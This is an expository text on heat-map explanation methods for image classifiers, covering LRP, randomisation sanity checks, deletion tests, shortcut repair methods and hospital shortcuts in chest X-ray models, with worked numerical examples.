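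Suppose a unit has three inputs, with values 2, 1 and 1 and weights 1.5, 1 and −1. Their contributions are 3, 1 and −1, which add up to 3. Let the unit's relevance also be 3, as it would be if it were the output unit.

| Input × weight | Basic rule | ε rule (ε = 1) | αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1 × (−1) = −1 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −3.00 |
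| Total: 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

Under the basic rule, the first input receives 3/3 of the relevance, the second 1/3 and the third −1/3. With ε = 1, the denominator becomes 4, so a quarter of the relevance is lost. The αβ rule keeps the total but triples the negative relevance. Two people who both report that they "used LRP" can therefore show rather different maps.

LRP does not solve the saturation example. At *x* = 2 the ReLU unit outputs zero, so the score of 1 comes entirely from the constant, and all three rules give *x* a relevance of zero. For networks built from ReLU units, the basic rule gives each pixel its value times its gradient, if we count constants as extra inputs. Suppose that *R_j* = *x_j* · ∂f/∂*x_j* in some layer. For an active unit the denominator equals *x_j*, which cancels, leaving *R_i* = *x_i* · Σ_j *w_ij* · ∂f/∂*x_j*. That sum is the gradient with respect to *x_i*,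 so the formula also holds one layer down.

Multiplying by the input still changes the map considerably. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with plain gradients on a network playing the video game Breakout. The gradient maps were brightest around the ball instead of on it, marking places where the ball would have changed the network's output most. They also didn't show the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the wall of bricks. The LRP maps, which were made with other variants of the rule, did show it.

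For the Fisher vector classifier, Bach and colleagues passed the score back from the linear classifier to the patches. They then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes those maps coarse. They set ε to 100, accepting that this would lose some relevance. To check the maps, they scrambled regions in order of relevance, and the score fell faster than when they scrambled regions at random.

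### Sorting heat maps into groups

A person can look at a few dozen heat maps but not at thousands, and the tag appeared in only a fifth of the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups of similar ones. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, in this case 20 by 20 cells.
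3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, forming a network of links.
4. Work out how many groups the links form, and show a person examples from each.

The fourth step uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix defined as *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* has a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and *D* lists the number of links each map has. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues of *L* are zero. Real groups have a few stray links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

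SpRAy sorted the maps for the test set one class at a time. *Pascal voc2007数据集*, a Chinese blog post about the collection, counts 274 test pictures with horses, so SpRAy probably sorted 274 maps for that class. It found four groups of horse maps for the Fisher vector classifier. The groups marked, respectively, a horse and rider, the watermark in portrait pictures, the watermark in landscape pictures, and hurdles and other features of riding events. The deep network's horse maps formed a single group.

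SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that nobody had noticed when looking through the heatmaps by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded oblong ones by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue strips, and for a small group of pictures the heatmaps highlighted those strips. The aeroplane score fell when the strips were replaced with random noise, and it rose when plain sky-blue strips were added to pictures without aeroplanes. The network was therefore using the strips, though it did not depend mainly on them.

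### Cats, dogs and the same watermark

The horse case persuaded many people that heat maps show what a model has learned. But a method might mark a copyright tag only because it has sharp edges and stands out from its background. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Feature salience*, using a watermark whose role in training they controlled.

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, repeating the training with five random divisions of the pictures and five random starting points. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability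 that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label. If heat maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should be much brighter in the confounded networks' maps than in those of the balanced networks.

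To compare the maps, Clark and colleagues made a watermarked copy of every test picture. They applied Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP values from gradients) and Deconvolution (an older method that projects a network's activity back onto the pixels). For each map, they divided the average pixel importance in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever version the network had learned from.

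They then calculated R², the share of the variation in this ratio that a given factor accounts for. Whether the test picture had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced version accounted for only 2% or 3%. Training accounted for more, 8% to 31%, when they included the networks trained without watermarks. But those networks' maps gave the watermark the most importance of all, so the difference doesn't help anyone find shortcuts. A simple edge-detection filter, with no trained network, also produced maps in which the watermark stood out.

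Another test reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and retrained the networks. The pictures carried the same information and the networks performed just as well, but adding the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε rule assigned to its area. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. A likely reason is that Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, like basic LRP, multiplies by the pixel's value, and a pale watermark has values near zero on the reversed scale. This can't be the full explanation, because the αβ rule also uses the pixel values and its result did not reverse.

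### What the re-test leaves standing

Clark and colleagues have undermined the inference that if the heat map is bright on the tag, the classifier has learned to associate the tag with horses. A network that had learned no such association could produce much the same map. The result also casts doubt on larger procedures that use heat maps as raw material, such as SpRAy. Grouping maps by where they are bright will find marks that the classifier relies on, but also marks that the heat-map method highlights for other reasons.

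One reason for caution about how far the result reaches is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution before averaging. This makes sense for measuring importance regardless of class, but it discards the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence against it. The watermark was evidence for "dog" in the confounded networks' training data but not in the balanced networks' data. Signed maps might therefore have separated the two kinds of network better, and the original horse maps were signed.

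The R² figures also pool test pictures with and without a watermark. Training can make less difference when there is no watermark to highlight, so pooling probably lowers the share of variance that training explains, but I would not rely too heavily on this inference.

Even when only the watermarked pictures are compared, the ratios for confounded and balanced networks overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart by eye, except under the αβ rule.

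A deeper objection concerns what a heat map is for. Clark and colleagues ask whether it marks features that carry information about the label, but a map is usually called faithful if it marks whatever the output depends on, which can be different. Suppose the translucent logo lies across a dog's ear. A good network may use the logo's pixels to infer what the ear looks like underneath, even if the logo itself doesn't predict the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and a map that marks it is faithful, though it may mislead someone looking for shortcuts. The networks that had never seen a watermark also did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures, so their output did depend on it. But this defence of the maps doesn't easily explain the results with the reversed brightness code, where the maps changed a great deal and performance did not.

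Clark and colleagues tested one kind of convolutional network with default settings and did not test a Fisher vector classifier. Their watermark covered about 12% of the picture, far more than a small tag in a corner. Prominence alone also doesn't explain the horse photograph result, because the tag was just as visible to the deep network, yet that network's map did not highlight it. However, the Fisher vector map used the ε rule and the deep network's map used the αβ rule, so some of the difference between the maps may come from the rules. Tests that scramble a network's weights address the same concern by checking whether the map changes at all.

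Removing the tag from the photograph made the classifier miss the horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a car made it detect a horse. These results hold whether or not the heat map is accurate. The map helped by suggesting which of the many possible edits to try.

Editing a picture proves only that the output depends on the tag in that picture, and a classifier can also react to a pasted mark just because it is unfamiliar. The horse case is convincing because adding the tag raised the horse score and removing it lowered the score, the deep network did not react to the same edits, and the classifier did better on tagged horses across the test set. Someone who finds a bright watermark in a heat map should run the same checks before calling it a shortcut.

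### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The Fisher vector classifier learned its shortcut from labels, because the tag was associated with the label "horse". Many newer vision models first learn from large unlabelled collections, and developers then build classifiers on top of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* that these models also have shortcuts. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, cite that work as evidence that large and varied training data do not solve the problem. A model trained without labels still has to keep some features of a picture and drop others, and a classifier built on it can use any of the kept features as a shortcut.

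Bender and colleagues' own results also support this. They used tissue slides on which the hospital of origin was strongly linked to the presence of cancer. A network trained from scratch reached an average accuracy of 55.3% over the four combinations of diagnosis and hospital, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier built on UNI, a large model for tissue images, reached 70.6%. The large model helped, but the shortcut still greatly reduced accuracy.

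### Repairing a classifier

Cropping out the tags and retraining fixes the horse classifier if someone knows about the tags and can remove them from every picture. Classifiers can also rely on cues that cannot be cropped out, such as the hospital an image came from, hair colour or cell size, so researchers have developed more general methods.

Some methods need to know which training pictures contain the shortcut. GroupDRO trains the classifier to do better on whichever group it handles worst, such as horses without a tag. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Two ClArC methods look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for being sensitive to it.

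Bender and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), doesn't need such group labels. A generative model alters a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher", who can be a person, then judges whether the feature that ought to matter has changed. If the classifier labels a face "smiling" only because a copyright tag has appeared, the teacher rejects the change. CFKD then adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label and retrains the classifier on the larger set.

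They compared the methods on 1,000 pictures per task. The link between shortcut and label was 0.96, on a scale where 1 means no exceptions. In one task, which resembles the horse case, the classifier decides whether a person is smiling, and a copyright tag in the corner is more opaque for one answer than for the other. The figures are average accuracies over the four groups, in per cent.

| Method | Faces with a copyright tag | Tissue slides |
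|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| GroupDRO | 56.3 | 72.6 |
| DFR | 53.0 | 71.9 |
| P-ClArC | 65.9 | 72.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 81.3 |
| CFKD | 79.6 | 78.7 |

Every method helped, but none came close to removing the problem on these two tasks. On the faces, the best repaired classifier was still wrong about one time in five. RR-ClArC did best on the tissue slides, so the ranking also depends on the task. On an industrial task, sorting egg follicles in rat tissue, the shortcut was size, and CFKD raised accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%.

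These comparisons gave the rival methods one advantage and CFKD another. The rivals received perfect information about which pictures contained the shortcut, which developers rarely have. In most experiments, CFKD's teacher was another network that had learned from data without the shortcut, and a developer who had such a network would have little need to repair the old one. A human teacher also produced a clear improvement, but on a simple artificial task with grey squares. The choice of generative model also matters a great deal. With one alternative, CFKD did equally well on the faces but brought no improvement on the tissue slides.

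Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran a further comparison under harsher conditions, with little data and very few exceptions to the shortcut. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and CFKD was the most consistent. Both authors had also worked on CFKD, so this is not an independent confirmation. They tested the methods that need group labels with both the true labels and labels from SpRAy, and found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups. Choosing between repaired classifiers was unreliable because the validation pictures contained the same shortcut and hardly any exceptions.

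## Randomised networks: testing whether a heat map depends on the model

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers destroys everything it has learned. If a heat map explains the trained network, it should look quite different afterwards. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and two popular methods failed it outright. In one example, they took an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, and made one heat map with a trained network and another with a copy whose weights were all random. The two maps are hard to tell apart.

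The watermark re-test compared networks that had learned different things. Randomisation is a cruder test because it compares a trained network with one that has learned nothing. A method that fails this test has a more basic problem.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

The X-ray maps came from guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient. To compute an ordinary gradient, a program works back from the score through each layer. At a ReLU unit, it passes the gradient on if the unit was active and replaces it with zero if the unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation also replaces every negative gradient with zero. If *R* is the gradient arriving from above and *f* is the unit's output, the unit passes down

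R′ = R if R > 0 and f > 0, and R′ = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, each with a weight of 1, and the score is the first unit's output minus the second's. Brightening the pixel raises both outputs equally, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 at the second unit, keeps the +1 at the first, and gives the pixel a value of 1. Its pictures are sharp and clean, but they can show a pixel influencing the score when it does not.

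Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The outputs of that layer form a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. Grad-CAM first measures how strongly the score *S_c* for class *c* depends on each feature map *A^k*, by averaging the gradient over the map's *Z* positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

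Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k ).

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the weighted sum at a position where their values are 4 and 2 is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4. Where their values are 1 and 3, the sum is −0.4, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so enlarging it to full size produces smooth blobs. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these blobs by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to add fine detail.

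### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they randomised the weights of a trained network from the output end downwards and made new heat maps after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

The second check used a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. A large network can do this by memorising the pictures, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If its heat maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be explaining how pictures relate to labels.

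Both checks need a way to measure how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

- Rank correlation with signs, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, from strongest evidence for the class to strongest evidence against it.
- Rank correlation without signs, which compares only the size of the attributions.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of values in small windows.
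- The correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the edges in each part of a map.

The results for randomised weights were as follows.

| Method | What happened to the heat maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed substantially | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed | Fail |
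| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Kept the object's outline, but the signs changed | Mixed |

For Integrated Gradients, the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. When signs were ignored, the correlation stayed high, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several more randomisation steps. Even Grad-CAM's pass depended on the measure, because by SSIM its maps changed as little as those of guided backpropagation.

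### Why the maps look like edge drawings

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness or colour. An edge detector is not trained and does not use the classifier, yet its output closely resembled some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a heat map can easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

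To see why an untrained network would pick out edges, they analysed a very small one. It applies a single three-by-three patch of weights across the picture, sends each result through a ReLU, and adds everything up. Nine units cover any given pixel (away from the border), and the pixel's gradient is

Σ_u a_u w_u,

where *w_u* is the weight between the pixel and unit *u*, and *a_u* is 1 if that unit is active and 0 if it is not. In an even area, such as clear sky, all nine units receive the same values and are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

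A second cause is that some methods, including Integrated Gradients, multiply by the input, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this multiplier in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation fell to almost half. They recommend looking at maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the structure comes from the picture.

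For a language model that classified film reviews, the explanations changed as soon as the top layer was randomised, whether or not they included the multiplier. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's attribution is a sum over that list, in which the multiplier's effects largely cancel out. A method that does badly on this test with photographs may therefore pass it with text.

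### The similarity measure can decide the result

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that Integrated Gradients maps for handwritten digits hardly changed after randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result to two choices in the analysis, one of which was to include the black pixels that make up about 80% of a typical digit picture. With a black baseline, those pixels always score zero, so any two maps agree on them. Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are shared zeros.

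When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers gives about the same correlation. The experiment had also ignored signs, and when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly had both helped to develop Integrated Gradients, but they claimed only that this experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, and said that they had not shown it to be trustworthy either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then reported results both with and without signs.

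SSIM has a different weakness. For a window in two maps *A* and *B*, it is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where the μ's are averages, the σ²'s are variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the second factor. The test then reports very low similarity, which counts as a good result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the gradients of deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so gradient methods can do well on this test for a bad reason.

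They compared the ranking from the randomisation test with one from a test that blurs the most important regions and records how far the score falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on the blurring test, although they had done worse on the randomisation test. Five of the six researchers had helped to introduce LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. However, the point about noise follows from the formula, and anyone can check it.

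A similarity measure can also make a method look worse than it is. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own heat map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between its old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means proportional. But the rank correlation was negative, and the maps' top tenths of patches by importance overlapped by only 10.9%, where chance would give about 10%. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps with no negative values.

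*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead measures the distance between the calculations that produce the heat maps. This distance distinguished trained networks from randomised ones even when their maps looked alike, so similar maps can come from very different calculations.

### The network and the task matter too

Randomising part of a network may leave its behaviour largely unchanged. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of such a network, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should also stay much the same in that case, so a method could do better on the test only by becoming less faithful.

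The lower layers also limit how much a map can change. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface cannot affect the score, whatever the weights above them. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation has any effect. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) is also cautious, using the test as a complementary check on a new method and acknowledging the test's known shortcomings.

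The same method can pass the randomisation test on one network and fail it on another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They concluded that the result depended more on the network than on the method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0. That network has no ReLU units, so the method's rule about negative gradients never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomisation. The test used only 15 images, and part of the scoring was subjective.

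Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object more generally that the task itself can cause a method to fail the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a good map for a trained network should mark it. The map for a random network will mark it too if that network merely preserves the shapes in the picture. The two maps then look alike, and the method fails the test even though it may be working correctly.

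They designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each picture paired an object from one group of five ImageNet classes with an object from another group, and the label depended only on the first group. For a picture of an espresso next to a baboon, the correct label was "espresso", so a good map should not mark the baboon. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked only the espresso for the trained network, but they marked both objects for a random network and for one that had not yet learned the new task.

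Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, and the randomisation tests had shown that this can be misleading. They accept that a map must depend on the model to explain it, but argue that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed once the task was suitable.

### What passing the test proves

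A program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and overlay the resulting noise on the picture. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass both checks, but its maps would explain nothing. This is why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

In the watermark re-test, a less artificial example, the heat maps changed with training, but not in a way that would help anyone find a shortcut.

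A heat map only has to change if the randomisation changes what the network computes. Randomising all the weights usually does this, but randomising a single layer may not. If a method still produces the same map when all the weights are random, it is no use for debugging that network on that task. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns against concluding that such a method never responds to weights.

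### Deleting pixels in order of importance

Deletion tests the map of a trained network more directly. It removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the classifier's score as it goes. If the score depends on those pixels, it should fall quickly. The area under the score curve measures this, and a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

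Suppose a photograph of a wolf has four equal parts, two showing snow and two showing the wolf, and the classifier relies mostly on the snow. One heat map ranks the snow first and another ranks the wolf first. The deletion test covers one part at a time with grey.

| Share deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
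| Animal first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.550 |

The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring scores, each multiplied by the step of 0.25. For the first map, this is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.275. The map that ranks the snow first does better, as it should.

If the test covers parts of the image with white instead of grey, and the classifier does not distinguish white from snow, covering the snow does not change the score. Covering the animal still lowers it.

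| Share deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| Animal first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.575 |

The ranking has reversed, although the classifier and both maps have not changed. LIME's explanations also depend on the fill colour, so checking LIME with deletion could repeat its errors.

### Faithfulness tests on breast scans

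Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect on a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran the deletion test on 116 scans and handled the deleted patches in four ways. The first two, "black" and "white", replaced them with extreme values outside the range of the scans, and the third used the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the deleted patches out of the transformer's calculation. The table shows the average area for three methods and for a random ordering of the patches.

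| Method | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

(HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights that a transformer uses to pass information between patches.)

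With black patches, a random deletion order did slightly better than HiResCAM and barely worse than the best method, whereas with attention masking it was clearly the worst. Black patches probably disturb the network so much that the order of deletion hardly matters. Whether Grad-CAM or Gradient Attention Rollout ranked higher also depended on the replacement, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error. There is stronger evidence that a poor choice of replacement can hide the difference between a useful map and a random one.

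The result also depended on whether a map was specific to one class. Poolpol and colleagues made a general version of Grad-CAM by averaging its maps over the three classes, and its area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the value for the random order. A comparison between a class-specific method and a general one may therefore reflect this difference more than how well either method works.

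The classifier labelled only 57% of the test scans correctly. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a faithful map should describe a poor classifier as accurately as a good one, but the ranking may not apply to more accurate models.

### Retraining the classifier and planting the answer

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, which deals with unfamiliar fill colours by including them in training. Researchers replace the pixels that a method ranks highest with a fill colour in every training picture, then train a new network on the altered pictures. If the new network is much less accurate, the replaced pixels must have carried useful information. Several attribution methods reportedly did hardly better on this test than a random ranking.

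The drawback of retraining is that it measures how useful the pixels are to a new network rather than whether the original one used them. Suppose every horse photograph had a copyright tag in two corners and the original classifier used only the left one. A correct map would mark the left tag, but once that tag was deleted, the new network could learn from the right one and be just as accurate, so the correct map would score badly. A later method called ROAD avoids retraining and replaces deleted pixels with values that look more natural.

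Researchers can also design a task in which they know what a successful network must use, as with the espresso and baboon pictures. This comes closest to testing faithfulness directly, but it works only if the network can't solve the task in some unexpected way. Chaszczewicz adds that a method that correctly identifies what the network uses in such a task may still fail on real data.

### Better localisation without better faithfulness

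In medicine, researchers often check whether a heat map falls on the tumour. Some also train classifiers to produce maps that do. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which rewards a network if its Grad-CAM map moves with the picture, for example when the picture is flipped left to right. The study compared CGC with ordinary training on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, covering three types of tumour.

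| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point lies on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heat on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps from CGC fell on the tumour more often, but of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so they don't show that CGC made the maps less faithful, but they also give no reason to think it made them more faithful. The comparison covers one dataset, one type of network and one random starting point.

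These scans also call for caution because earlier research had found that a classifier can predict the type of tumour from parts of the picture outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were about 94% accurate or better, but the brightest point of the map lay on the tumour less than 13% of the time. A measure of overlap with the tumour cannot distinguish poor maps from maps that correctly show that the networks relied on something else.

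### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a large group of methods, attributions are not guaranteed to reveal how a model behaves. The tests so far assume that a good enough attribution would do so. The theorem applies to methods that are complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. The methods must also be linear, which roughly means that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The set of possible models must also be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these conditions, using attributions to infer how the model behaves may be no better than guessing.

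Three models, each with a single input *x*, show how this can happen. Each graph joins the points in the table with straight lines and continues in the same direction beyond *x* = 2. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | Attribution | If *x* rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The score stays the same |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The score rises |
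| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | The score falls |

Completeness requires the attribution to be *f*(2) − *f*(0) = 1 in all three cases. Someone who knows only this number cannot tell whether raising *x* would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Having more inputs doesn't solve the problem if the model adds up one such function for each input, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP then treat each input in the same way.

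The theorem describes what can happen across a class of models. Attributions may still be useful for some networks that people actually train, because those networks' outputs may bend less sharply between the baseline and the picture. But a user would need evidence of that for the network in question.

Bilodeau and colleagues also identify cases where the result does not apply. If the model is linear, its attributions show how it responds to changes. For extremely small changes, the gradient measures the response, and in the example it is 0, 0.5 and −1 for the three models. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, for example by removing the copyright tag from horse photographs and adding it to pictures without horses. Such a test requires a specific question, such as whether the tag raises the horse score, and enough pictures to be confident of the answer.

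## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Shortcuts in medical images are often harder to spot than the copyright tag in the corner of a horse photograph. Each hospital has its own scanners, image processing and mix of patients, and these leave traces throughout the X-ray. If a disease is common at one hospital and rare at another, a classifier can score well by recognising the hospital.

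### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. They kept X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, for testing. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

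On new images from the two training hospitals combined, the network had an AUROC of 0.931 (the chance that it scores an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without). On images from Indiana, the AUROC fell to 0.815. Oddly, the network did worse on each training hospital separately than on the two combined, with an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

This happens because knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia. A program could ignore the X-ray and rank every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Given the rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test set come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images come from the NIH. If we draw one image of each kind, the program ranks them correctly with probability 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736. The two images come from the same hospital, and so tie, with probability 0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.248. Counting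 a tie as half a success gives 0.736 + 0.124 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps were bright on the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. But on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity. Because these maps explain the hospital network, they show that the shortcut was available but not that the pneumonia network used it.

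Zech and colleagues provided better evidence for that by varying how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but divided the cases differently between the hospitals, then trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
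|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network's performance at those hospitals improved as the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, but none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise and the apparent decline there may be partly chance. The rise in the third column is much more certain.

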